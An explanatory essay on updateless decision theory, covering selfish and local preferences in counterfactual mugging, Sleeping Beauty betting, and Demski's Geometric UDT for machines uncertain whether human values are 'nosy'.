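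But by "chance" Bradley and Stefánsson mean an objective probability, not an agent's degree of belief, and the couple's 80 percent was only an estimate. Suppose they learn that the company had given the job to someone else before they made their plan. Bob then had no chance of California, and a plan to fall back on Atlanta was a plan to move there for certain. By the real chances, that plan scored 0.10 and a plan to fall back on Boston scored 0.20. A couple who cared about real chances should now move to Boston, and would be right to pay the penny. An updateless couple would still move to Atlanta, for the sake of an outcome, Bob in California, that was possible only according to their estimate.

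## Will versions of one agent that care only about their own worlds cooperate?

Suppose an egoist is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist cares about both copies, since each will be a future self, so she wants the chooser to choose the two units for the other copy. But the chooser will also be an egoist, so it will take the one unit for itself. She therefore has a reason to turn herself into some other kind of agent before she is copied.

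This example comes from the discussion of Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). A coin toss creates the same conflict for someone with purely local preferences. Before the toss, the person cares about both later selves, but each later self will care only about its own world. Both will still want things to go well in "my world", but the phrase will refer to a different world for each. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) that two nationalists can likewise both believe in "my country right or wrong" and want different things because they live in different countries.

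People's preferences also shift predictably in ordinary life. LessWrong gives the example of someone who values $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but would much rather have $200 in a year and a week than $100 in a year. That person is impatient, but someone with local preferences need not be impatient or weak-willed, because her preferences shift when she learns which world she is in.

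DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* denies that such a conflict is a fault, drawing on the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that a person at different times isn't a single decision-maker. If so, the tails self is no more obliged to carry out the earlier self's plan than a stranger would be. But the earlier self still has a motive to bind the later ones, just as parents can have a motive to put money in trust for children who would rather spend it now, without believing that they and their children are one decision-maker.

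### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Dai asks how selfishness could work as a way of making decisions, and describes three designs.

| Design | What the agent values | Does it pay Omega after tails? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What it will itself perceive | No |
| Fixed | How things go for whoever fits a detailed description of it, written into its values at the start | Yes, if both selves fit the description |
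| Narrowing | At first, how things go for everyone; after each observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation | No |

The perceiving agent resembles AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that might be producing its observations. A commenter describes a simplified AIXI that considers only two environments, one where Omega's coin lands heads and one where it lands tails, each with probability 1/2. Once it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails environment a probability of 1, so paying looks like a pure loss.

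The narrowing agent refuses for a different reason. It may still take the heads world into account, but it no longer cares about anyone there, because nobody in that world has seen tails. Before the toss, both kinds of agent would have wanted to become agents that pay. Dai therefore says they are not reflectively consistent, meaning they would choose to change how they decide.

The fixed agent avoids the conflict, but Dai doesn't think people could start out this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. A commenter replied that a pointer would be enough. A number in a computer's memory can pick out a position in a file without describing what is there, as long as the number stays on the same computer. Similarly, a brain could value "the person this brain belongs to". This may explain how a baby can be selfish, but it doesn't make her values as stable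 as the fixed agent's. If someone copies her, each copy's pointer will refer to that copy, and the copies will disagree just as the nationalists do.

### How UDT avoids the conflict

Dai returns to the problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He says UDT deals with "indexical" values, which depend on who or where the agent is, only by assuming that the agent has none. The assumption is easy to miss because it lies in the utility function's input, a complete account of what happens that doesn't mark anyone in it as "me".

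An updateless agent can therefore have a local preference only in the form it takes before any observation. It can't also have the tails self's later wish for a pleasant evening in this world alone. When it pays Omega, it follows the earlier self's values, and no later self disagrees and needs to be persuaded.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* argues for paying by explicitly assuming that the heads universe and the tails universe have equal weight, and it tells the reader to think of herself as all her copies at once. A tails self who cares only about her own world will reject that assumption, and recalculating the payoffs won't change her mind. Dai thinks people do seem to have indexical values, and in 2023 he listed what to do about them among the problems for which he knew of no definitive solution.

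### What would a selfish agent keep if it rewrote itself?

Dai argues that an AI whose values narrow in this way would freeze its current values if it could edit them, because keeping them is the best way to satisfy them.

Suppose a woman with narrowing values freezes them at noon on Monday. At that moment she cares about everyone who has made exactly the observations she has. All her later selves will have made those observations too, whatever they see afterward, so she will keep caring about every branch that splits from hers after noon. But she has already stopped caring about versions of herself who saw something different on Sunday, and freezing her values won't bring that concern back.

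Whether she pays depends on when she learned the result, not when the coin landed. If Omega tosses its coin on Wednesday and it lands tails, she will pay. If she already saw it land tails on Sunday, she will refuse. If it landed on Sunday but nobody told her the result until Wednesday, she will pay, because on Monday her heads and tails versions had seen all the same things. An agent that considers only what its acts cause would bind itself to pay only if Omega also hadn't made its prediction yet, since rewriting itself can't affect a prediction already made.

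Freezing desires has an odd consequence. Suppose two women have the same selfish desires, but one froze hers on Monday and the other will freeze hers on Friday. On Wednesday, each learns that her coin has landed tails. The first woman pays and the second refuses, although they differ only in when they freeze their desires.

A person might instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, and try to undo the changes. She would then need to decide how far back to go. Dai points out that if she went back to before her first observation, she would care about everyone and no longer be selfish. He also mentions that she could keep both her values and her way of making decisions, perhaps because she would dislike making decisions in a way that felt too alien. He doesn't choose between these options.

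Her selfish values support freezing but can't support rewinding, because rewinding would mean giving up things she wants for people she doesn't care about. Any reason to rewind must come from somewhere else, such as impartial ethics. Dai allows for this, since people don't judge their values only by those same values. But then the ethical view justifies her concern for other worlds, and the instability of selfishness only prompted her to think about it.

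### The mugging as a bargain between two selves

Garrabrant describes a gamer as a coalition of versions, one for each world he might turn out to be in. We can treat the person facing Omega's coin the same way. The heads self and the tails self each want as much money as possible in their own world, and neither cares about the other's. Suppose they have equal power and each starts with W dollars. Whether they agree to pay depends on how they combine their interests.

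| How the coalition scores a policy | Score for paying | Score for refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds their money | 2W + 9,900 | 2W | Pay |
| Multiplies their total wealth | (W + 10,000)(W − 100) | W² | Pay if W is above about $101 |
| Multiplies their gains, measured from not paying | None, because the tails self's gain is −100 | 0 | Refuse |
| Multiplies their gains, measured from each self's worst result | 10,000 × 0 | 0 × 100 | Tie |

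For the second row, multiplying out the brackets gives W² + 9,900W − 1,000,000. This is more than W² when W is more than 1,000,000 ÷ 9,900, or about 101. So if each self starts with $102, the coalition agrees to pay, although this leaves the tails self with only $2. If Omega asked for $9,000 instead of $100, the coalition would agree only if each self started with more than $90,000.

A coalition that multiplies its selves' wealth makes the same choices as a single cautious person who plans before the toss and whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. This is because multiplying amounts to adding logarithms, as with Alice and Bob. The rule is therefore not specific to cooperation between worlds. The person's caution gives the tails self some protection, but it doesn't give that self a right to refuse.

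In the third row, if the selves start from what each would have without a deal, the tails self can only lose by making one. Nash bargaining never leaves a party worse off than having no deal, so the selves don't make one. Normally the winner could compensate the loser, but the heads self can't send money to another world.

The last row uses one of the disagreement points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest, in which each self gets its worst result. The heads self misses the prize and the tails self loses $100. Measured from there, one of them gains nothing whether they always pay or never pay. They can do better by agreeing to pay with some probability q. If Omega awards the prize with the same probability, the heads self gains an average of $10,000q and the tails self $100(1 − q). The product of these gains is highest when q is one half, whatever the size of the prize, so the coalition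 would still pay half the time if the prize were $1 million.

Once the coin has landed, not paying seems the most natural of these starting points, since the tails self keeps the $100 by default. Before the toss, it is harder to say who could veto anything, because there is only one person and she cares about both of her future selves.

Local selves may still be able to cooperate when an agreement benefits both of them. In the ordinary mugging, the tails self vetoes paying because only the heads self benefits. But suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and rewards a self if its counterpart would pay. Each self then gains $9,900 if both pay, so neither has a reason to veto an agreement to pay. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by refusing to pay whatever the other does, but both do better if both pay than if both refuse.

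### Who could enforce the bargain?

If the coin lands tails, the self who would lose the money also decides whether to hand it over. The heads self can't punish a refusal, and Omega doesn't. An agreement to refuse therefore needs no enforcement, but an agreement to pay holds only if the earlier self did something in advance to secure it or the tails self complies voluntarily.

Armstrong lists several things an earlier self could do, such as putting money in escrow, making a public commitment or changing her own motives. She could also decide to be a consistent person and work at it. An escrow deposit of more than $100 would work like Nesov's $1,000 forfeit. If the agreement is to pay half the time, she would also need a device that makes the choice and that the tails self can't override.

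She might pay a large fee for such a contract. If she adds her selves' money together, she would pay up to $4,950. If she multiplies their wealth and each has $1,000, she would pay up to about $800, although this would leave the tails self with less than $100.

None of this helps someone who, like Nesov's agent, first hears about the game after the coin has landed. She might still pay because she wants to be the kind of person who would have agreed, or because she has some concern for the heads world. But then her preferences are no longer purely local, and she isn't paying because of the bargain.

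An agent wouldn't need contracts if it could rely on its later versions to decide as it does. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time and sketches some basic results for several versions of UDT. An agent with narrowing values doesn't keep those values, because after every observation it cares about fewer people than before.

### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

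Armstrong studies an easier case, in which the copies don't know which of them they are. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed heads, the experiment then ends. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday with a drug and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is, and she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she be willing to pay for it?

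Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of one half or one third when she wakes. Armstrong doesn't try to settle this. He uses only the coin's ordinary probability of one half, together with what she cares about. Suppose she treats her two wakings after tails as two people and wants the highest total well-being. At a price of x pounds, she buys two winning coupons after tails or one losing coupon after heads, so her average gain is

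½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x

She should buy at any price below 67 pence. If she cares about the average well-being of her selves, two winning selves count the same as one, so her average gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x and her limit is 50 pence. An altruist who also averages over other people has a limit between 50 and 67 pence, which is about 65 pence with ten others.

Armstrong finds that a selfish Beauty's limit depends on what "selfish" means. He uses a variant in which the experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails. The two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and after heads each is equally likely to be the one created.

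| | Heads, only Beauty exists | Heads, only Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Beauty's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | |
| Beauty cares only about the person physically continuous with her | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 67p |
| After heads, Beauty cares about whoever exists, since they are psychologically identical to her | −x | −x | 1 − x | 50p |

The physically selfish Beauty has the same limit as someone who cares about the total, and the psychologically selfish Beauty has the same limit as someone who cares about the average. So the price she accepts doesn't show whether she is selfish. In a footnote, Armstrong says that selfishness isn't a stable concept, and that agents who can change their definition of it will want to. This is close to Dai's conclusion, although Armstrong reaches it by asking which people count as oneself.

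UDT implies that different views about anthropic probability are really different preferences, and Dai worries that it is unclear where those preferences come from. Few people who argue for one third would say they are describing how much they care about their copies.

Armstrong also has to explain why selfish copies should choose together. His principle that an agent can commit its later selves doesn't cover them, because they have different preferences. He relies instead on the principle that two situations call for the same decision if they offer the same possible joint choices with the same payoffs for each person. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object, and suggests thinking of the principle as a deal that every selfish agent would want all of them to follow. The deal is easy to accept here because each copy buys her own coupon without knowing that she will lose, unlike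 the tails self in the mugging, who does know.

### Copies that aren't identical

Armstrong defines a linking to cover agents who aren't exact copies. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of choices two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents who believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, which confirms the belief. If they believe they will choose differently, both will defect, so that belief is false. An agent following anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then picks the act with the highest expected utility given that linking.

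The Beauties' belief that they will choose alike can confirm itself at some prices and not at others. Armstrong supposes that each Beauty has an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. The belief then confirms itself if the price is below 67 pence or above about 72 pence, but not in between.

He says the theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide the gains when the agents differ. Sleeping Beauty's copies don't need one, because they all face the same bet. In the mugging, the dispute is entirely about how to divide the gains, and a linking can't settle it because the heads self has no choice to make and so can't offer anything in return.

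### Why shared values aren't enough

Even versions with the same values can fail to cooperate if they choose separately. Suppose rescuers in many worlds all want at least one world saved and face the earlier choice between plans A and B. The same plan works in every world, but none of the rescuers knows which one it is. Each rescuer wears a badge with an odd or an even number, and both kinds are common across the worlds. The rescuers should split between the plans, but the plans look equally good to each of them. If they all break ties alphabetically, they will all choose plan A, and there is a 50% chance that no world will be saved.

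Dai's original version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, allows this mistake, just as in the game with $10 and $20. Under the revised version, UDT 1.1, the rescuers choose among complete plans, so they can compare "odd numbers use A and even numbers use B" with "everyone uses A" and see that splitting up guarantees a rescue somewhere.

They still have to break a tie, because "odd numbers use A and even numbers use B" is just as good as "odd numbers use B and even numbers use A". If the odd-numbered rescuers follow the first plan and the even-numbered rescuers follow the second, everyone uses A again. So an agent that follows UDT 1.1 also needs a fixed order for searching through the policies, and all its versions must use the same order.

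A shared policy solves the rescuers' problem because they want the same thing. It helps much less when selves have opposed interests. Under both versions of UDT, the tails self should pay Omega because both use the earlier self's values. A tails self with its own values can understand the policy and still prefer to keep the $100.

### How much must they know about each other?

The rescuers must know that they have the same aims, consider the same possible observations, break ties in the same way and plan from the same starting point. The women who froze their values on Monday and Friday would plan from different starting points. But the rescuers needn't be alike in every respect. Two versions of a person might draw quite different pictures and still reason identically about a simple bet.

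In the game where Omega asks both selves for $100, a fairly weak resemblance can be enough for them to cooperate. Suppose a self treats her choice as evidence about her counterpart's, and thinks they will choose alike with probability r. Paying is then worth 10,000r − 100 on average and refusing is worth 10,000(1 − r), so paying is better if r is above 0.505, only slightly more than chance. If the prize were $150 instead of $10,000, r would have to be above about 0.83. A self who considers only what her act causes would refuse in either case, whatever the value of r.

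The right value of r for a real person is hard to determine. Dai notes that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, and can therefore treat the link between its choice and another agent's as a well-defined mathematical problem. People can't do this. Someone who has spent an hour thinking about whether to pay may resemble only those versions of herself who also spent an hour on it, and she has no obvious way to find out how many there are.

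Dai raises a further difficulty about a population made up mostly of agents who follow UDT or a similar theory, with a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. If they meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the causal decision theorists do better than the rest. The same could happen among versions of one person. Suppose 95 percent of them pay in the two-way game, the rest have quietly decided not to, and Omega checks each self against a randomly chosen counterpart. The payers end up with $9,400 on average and the refusers with $9,500.

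## What happens when an updateless agent is unsure of its values and those values are nonlocal?

An updateless agent chooses its policy before it observes anything, which seems to cause trouble if it has to learn from its observations what it should value. Abram Demski discusses this problem in *Geometric UDT* (2025). Someone might think that a superintelligent machine should use UDT, and also that it will have to learn human values because they are too complicated to write down. But learning sounds like updating on evidence, which UDT never does.

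In Demski's example, a machine's builders have narrowed human values down to puppies or rainbows and consider the two equally likely. The machine can work out which one people value within three seconds of starting up, and can then fill the universe with either. In the rainbow world, where people value rainbows, a universe of rainbows is worth 100. In the puppy world, a universe of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. In each world, a universe filled with the other thing is worth nothing.

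The machine has four possible policies. Their expected values depend on whether what people value in one world also counts in the other.

| Policy | Each value applies only where people hold it | Each value applies in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

If each value applies only where people hold it, always making rainbows is worth 100 in one world and nothing in the other, or 50 on average. Making what people value is worth 100 in one world and 90 in the other, or 95 on average. The machine therefore finds out what people want and makes it, without revising its prior. UDT and learning don't conflict here, because a policy can prescribe different actions after different observations.

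### Nosy hypotheses

The right-hand column assumes that both hypotheses are nosy. A hypothesis about an agent's values is nosy if it implies that those values apply even in worlds where the hypothesis is false. For example, a nosy hypothesis that people value puppies implies that puppies matter even in the rainbow world, where people would rather have rainbows. Demski credits the LessWrong user Diffractor with discovering and naming the problem.

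Demski supposes that both hypotheses count the two worlds equally. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. Always making puppies is worth nothing in the first case and 180 in the second, for an average of 90. Making what people value produces one world of each, as does making what they don't value, so either policy is worth 100 in the first case and 90 in the second, for an average of 95. The best policy is to make rainbows whatever the evidence shows, so a machine that follows it will fill the universe with rainbows even after it learns that everyone around it loves puppies.

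A preference can be nonlocal without being nosy. Suppose that under the puppy hypothesis, puppies matter in every Everett branch where people value them, but not in other branches, and that the same holds for rainbows under the rainbow hypothesis. Then the best policy in every branch is to make what people there value, however many branches there are.

With these numbers, the hypotheses also have to be very nosy to cause trouble. Let c be the caring weight that the rainbow hypothesis gives to the puppy world. If the machine makes rainbows in the puppy world, it gives up 90 under the puppy hypothesis and gains 100c under the rainbow hypothesis, so it should do this only if c is above 0.9. But if the puppy world had room for 9,000 rainbows, the threshold would be 0.01, the same as in Omega's original offer.

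Only the rainbow hypothesis needs to be nosy for this to happen. If the puppy hypothesis counts only the puppy world, always making rainbows is still worth 100 and making what people value is still worth 95. Even if the builders gave the rainbow hypothesis a probability of only 1 percent, the machine would still fill the puppy world with rainbows if it could make more than 8,910 of them there. An unlikely hypothesis can therefore determine what happens in every world if it is nosy enough and the thing valued under it is easy enough to make.

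A commenter on Demski's earlier post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) questioned whether people's values are ever like this, and couldn't see how a machine could value paperclips even in the world where it values staples. Demski thought the description was basically right, and rephrased it as wanting there to be paperclips even in a world where one doesn't value them. Moral convictions often work this way. A woman who thinks slavery is wrong probably thinks it would still have been wrong if she had grown up approving of it. Her liking for chocolate is different, since she doesn't want a version of herself who hated chocolate to eat any. When Demski suggested calling hypotheses that aren't nosy "nice neighbors", one reader of *Geometric UDT* objected that such neighbors wouldn't care if everyone around them was being tortured.

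### How one world can contain facts about another

It isn't obvious how a nosy hypothesis could work mathematically. A utility function normally takes in one world and returns a score. To represent uncertainty about values, the score can depend on what people value in that world. If they value puppies, the function counts the puppies there, and if they value rainbows, it counts the rainbows. It would therefore never count the puppies in a world where people value rainbows.

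Demski answers that one world can contain facts about another. In the puppy world, somebody might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, or just think through what the machine would have done there. The result is a fact about the puppy world, so the utility function can depend on it. Such facts may exist even if nobody runs a simulation. If mathematical statements are true or false, some of them describe computations that closely match the rainbow world. Demski calls these facts "windows to other worlds", and stresses that nobody has to believe the other worlds are real.

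His example of a nosy value is caring about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Someone might care about which patterns the rules produce even if no computer ever runs them. A hypothesis whose score included puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life would be nosy too.

This shows that nosy values are mathematically possible, but someone who loves puppies may feel nothing on hearing that a certain computation contains a pattern resembling a puppy. Demski is concerned partly because hypotheses that our values are nosy are hard to keep out of a machine's prior. The builders could give all these hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski doesn't want to do that because human values may be nosy.

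A machine's beliefs about its own world can also make it behave as though its values were nosy. Suppose Omega lives in the puppy world, simulates the rainbow world, and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the simulated machine does. A machine that cared only about puppies in the puppy world would still have a reason to base its behaviour in the rainbow world on how Omega would respond.

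### Bargaining between the hypotheses

Demski proposes that the machine should treat its hypotheses about values as parties to a Nash bargain. For the disagreement point, he uses the policy of an updateful agent, which would give each hypothesis more control as it became more probable. If d is this updateful policy, the machine chooses the policy π that maximises

(R(π) − R(d)) × (P(π) − P(d))

where R is a policy's expected value if people value rainbows and P is its expected value if they value puppies. Demski calls the theory Geometric UDT, after Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality*.

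In the example with two nosy hypotheses, an updateful machine would make what people value, so R(d) is 100 and P(d) is 90. Let x be the amount of rainbow-filled universe across the two worlds, from 0 for none to 2 for both. The gains are then

100(x − 1) for rainbows and 90(1 − x) for puppies

If x is above 1, the puppy hypothesis loses, and if x is below 1, the rainbow hypothesis loses. There are no gains from trade, so x has to stay at 1. Always making rainbows is no longer acceptable, and people in the puppy world can have puppies.

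But the machine could also keep x at 1 by making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world. Under both hypotheses, this is exactly as good as making what people value. The bargaining rule doesn't favor either policy, so the machine needs a further instruction, such as to follow the updateful policy unless another is strictly better.

A commenter on the post observed that the formula needs another qualification, because two negative numbers have a positive product. If neither hypothesis is nosy, making what people don't value reduces the value from 100 to 0 under one hypothesis and from 90 to 0 under the other. The "gains" of −100 and −90 have a product of 9,000, so the formula would select the worst policy. The usual version of Nash bargaining avoids this by considering only agreements that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point. The commenter agreed that the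 problem is easy to assume away.

The result of the bargain also maximises expected utility, though not with the probabilities the builders started with. Demski describes this as replacing the machine's "honest prior" with a fair one. Suppose the weight on the rainbow hypothesis in the example falls from 50 percent to 9/19, or about 47.4 percent. A rainbow-filled universe is then worth 9/19 × 100, which equals the 10/19 × 90 that a puppy-filled universe is worth, so the machine no longer has a reason to favour rainbows. Demski remarks in the comments that probabilities in UDT feel more like a measure of how much the agent cares about each possibility. If so, replacing the honest prior needn't mean giving the machine false beliefs.

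The machine uses bargaining to set the weights and then maximises an ordinary weighted sum. Because the result maximises expected utility, Geometric UDT satisfies the independence axiom, which Garrabrant's married couple gave up.

### When both hypotheses can gain

Trade can benefit both hypotheses if each world is better at making what the other world's hypothesis values. Suppose the rainbow world can make 100 rainbows or 180 puppies, and the puppy world can make 200 rainbows or 90 puppies. Both hypotheses are nosy, and every rainbow or puppy is worth 1 under the hypothesis that values it.

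| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | 135 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 200 | 180 | 190 |

If the machine makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, it doubles the value under both hypotheses. The gains are 100 and 90, and no other policy gives a higher product. Ordinary UDT recommends the same policy because it has the highest average. So if people's values are nosy, a machine that just gives them what they value achieves only half the value it could.

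With different numbers, Geometric UDT and ordinary UDT disagree. Suppose the rainbow world can make 100 rainbows or 90 puppies, and the puppy world can make 300 rainbows or 90 puppies. Ordinary UDT makes only rainbows in both worlds, which is worth 400 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies. Under Geometric UDT, the rainbow world makes only puppies, while the puppy world devotes two thirds of its resources to rainbows and the rest to puppies. This makes 200 rainbows and 120 puppies in total, compared with 100 and 90 if each world makes what its people value.

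Under this policy, the machine gives people in the puppy world 30 puppies and 200 rainbows they don't care about, when they could have had 90 puppies. In return, the rainbow world has 90 puppies. If only the puppy world is real, its people have given up 60 real puppies for 90 that don't exist. Someone with truly nosy values would accept this, but if the builders have misjudged how nosy people's values are, the trade just makes those people worse off.

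### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski presents Geometric UDT as a way to make an earlier idea precise. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that was missing from its prior. A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan, while an open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best according to that prior.

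Their example is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. One driver's opponent can predict her and moves first. If she always keeps going, a normal opponent will swerve, and she gets 0. If her opponent keeps going, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by crashing. She sees her opponent keep going, and only then considers that an opponent might be crazy and keep going whatever she does.

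A closed-minded driver keeps to her plan and crashes, while an open-minded driver works out the probability p that she should originally have given to a crazy opponent. Never swerving has an expected payoff of −10p, and swerving when the opponent keeps going has a payoff of −1, so she should swerve if p is above one tenth. But a normal opponent can exploit this by keeping going on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy opponents and swerves, which leaves her with −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues think open-mindedness is worth this risk. They don't settle whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values.

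Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that updateless agents have a more general problem with learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in. But suppose its prior assigns probability one half to Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy matches an updateful agent's. The updateless agent will then turn down Omega's offers on Earth for the sake of rewards in Lizard World, even after it has seen that it is on Earth. A broad prior may contain many such worlds, each influencing how the agent behaves on Earth.

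One commenter replied that the incentives from different worlds may cancel out, since for every world that rewards an action, another may punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that they would all cancel. He still expected imaginary worlds to often influence the agent more than what it knew about its own world.

The puppies and rainbows example came from the same discussion. Demski had argued that if the builders of a machine were unsure which of two priors was right for people, they would want the machine to find out and update. A commenter answered that UDT could already do this. If one envelope contains $100, another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which, an updateless machine will do the calculation and open the one with the $100. Demski replied that this works only without nosy hypotheses. A nosy hypothesis about the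 envelopes would be that the left one contains $100 even in the world where the right one does.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page describes the general aim as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence. The original proposal was narrower. One of its authors commented that it was meant to cover only changes that come from thinking of new possibilities or reflecting philosophically on priors. In Demski's version, ordinary evidence about what people value can also make a difference, because it affects the disagreement point.

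### Which uncertainties are open to bargaining?

Geometric UDT doesn't specify how to divide the prior into hypotheses, and its advice depends on the division. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, they can't agree to pay, just as the heads and tails selves couldn't when each measured its gains relative to not paying. Demski had noticed this difficulty in 2024 but suggested that the two might still agree to some payments as part of a larger bargain.

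Now suppose that the hypotheses are about what people value, and each includes an even chance of heads. Paying is then worth $4,950 on average under both hypotheses, as long as money is equally useful for making puppies and rainbows, so the machine pays. It acts updatelessly about the coin because each hypothesis includes both outcomes of the toss, but it uses evidence about whether people value puppies or rainbows because the hypotheses differ on that.

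The builders therefore have to decide which uncertainties belong inside a hypothesis. Demski suggests giving more bargaining power to more probable hypotheses, which makes the result less sensitive to how finely the builders divide the prior. This doesn't help with the coin, because the tails hypothesis can't gain from paying, however much power it has.

In a 2024 post, Demski explores a compromise in a version of counterfactual mugging where Omega asks for $100 every week, always referring to the same coin toss, which landed tails. An updateless agent keeps paying forever because the offer looks as good the hundredth time as it did the first. Demski expects many people to feel more and more foolish about paying for a heads world that never happened.

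He then imagines that Omega will come five times, that the agent has $500 in either world, and that it maximises the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails. Paying twice leaves the agent with $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, so it should pay only twice. But this calculation measures gains from zero wealth. If the disagreement point is the updateful policy, as in Geometric UDT, the agent already has $500 after tails, so it won't pay at all.

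Demski also considers an agent that updates with a delay. It applies UDT to the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time, which keeps moving forward. Eventually it stops paying for the old toss, although it may still pay for new ones. A critic objected that this doesn't remove the conflict, because in any single decision the agent must either use what it has learned or keep the advantage of ignoring it. Demski replied that an agent can accept some offers and refuse others. Both points seem right, since an agent that accepts two of five offers gets only part of the advantage.

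### Is always making rainbows the right answer?

One commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that the machine in the nosy example does nothing wrong. The commenter reasoned that if the two worlds matter equally under both hypotheses, there is no point in finding out which world is real, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. The commenter suspected that this policy seems wrong because people don't really have nosy values and instead want the machine to follow a good process for working out what they value. If so, its builders should have given it that aim.

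Demski answered that a 50–50 split between puppies and rainbows may accurately describe what people want, in which case he agreed that the machine should make rainbows. But the split may instead represent uncertainty about definite values that people can't yet identify. In that case, he argued, the machine shouldn't maximise an average over its guesses, because Geometric UDT is better according to people's true values, whatever they are.

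The numbers don't support quite such a strong claim. These are the values of the two policies when both hypotheses are nosy:

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 |

If people's true values are nosy and favour rainbows, making what people value is worth only half as much as always making rainbows. Demski's claim holds if people's values apply only in their own world. The top row would then be 100 and 0, so making what people value would be at least as good in either case. He seems to recognise this in an earlier draft added to his reply, where he says the benefit of tying the machine's values to ours depends on our values not being nosy.

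Geometric UDT guarantees that people do at least as well by their true values as they would with an updateful machine. Always making rainbows doesn't, and Demski calls the result an avoidable catastrophe if people turn out to love puppies. In this example, the guarantee lowers the average from 100 to 95, which a cautious builder could reasonably accept. Demski mentions that one could justify this choice by treating uncertainty about values as too deep for exact probabilities, although this isn't his own argument. For example, someone who judged each policy by its worst result would choose 90 over 0.

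Another reason for bargaining doesn't depend on caution. The case for always making rainbows compares 100 under one hypothesis with 90 under another, as if both used the same units. If we multiply every number under the puppy hypothesis by 1.2, a universe of puppies is worth 108 and always making puppies becomes the best policy. There is no agreed way to fix the units. Without nosy hypotheses this doesn't matter, because making what people value is best under each hypothesis whatever the units. With nosy hypotheses, the units determine whether ordinary UDT always makes rainbows or always makes puppies, whereas Nash bargaining gives the same result in any units.

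### Hypotheses that are exact opposites

Demski points out a weakness in his own proposal. Suppose the machine also thinks people might want as many statues as possible, or as few as possible. Any change in the number of statues helps one of these hypotheses and harms the other, so no agreement can improve on the disagreement point for both, and both gains must be zero.

This also undermines bargains between the other hypotheses. In the example where trade doubled the number of both rainbows and puppies, the product of the gains was 100 × 90. Adding the two statue hypotheses makes it 100 × 90 × 0 × 0, which is zero. Having no agreement also scores zero, so the rule no longer favours the trade, even if the trade doesn't change the number of statues. Demski confirmed, in reply to a reader, that a single pair of opposed hypotheses is enough to cause this.

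An obvious repair is to maximise the product over only the hypotheses that can gain, while still making sure that no hypothesis does worse. This works for the statues, but it fails if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, because any gain for puppies would then be a loss under the hypothesis that people want as few puppies as possible. Demski expects this to happen often with machine learning, which tends to cover a very broad range of possible utility functions. He suggests the machine might have to bargain only on behalf of a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values.

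Even when bargaining fails completely, the machine can still fall back on the updateful policy, so people who turn out to value puppies will get puppies. But it loses the benefit of being updateless. For instance, if both outcomes of Omega's coin toss are possible under every hypothesis, paying would still be a good bet for anyone who wants the money, but a hypothesis on which people want as little money as possible would block it.

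### Giving the machine local preferences

Another commenter on *Geometric UDT* proposed a much simpler solution. The builders should have told the machine to make its actions in each world match the pattern of human behaviour it observes there, instead of telling it to maximise, across all worlds, whatever pattern it found. The machine would then make puppies in the puppy world and rainbows in the rainbow world, without any bargaining.

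This solves the original problem without requiring the builders to abandon UDT. The machine's aim applies only in worlds where people have the values in question, so the policies have the expected values in the left-hand column of the first table. The machine can still pay Omega when the toss has nothing to do with what people value. For example, if people value puppies, Omega might ask for one puppy after tails and offer a hundred after heads. The machine would accept because both outcomes belong to worlds where people value puppies.

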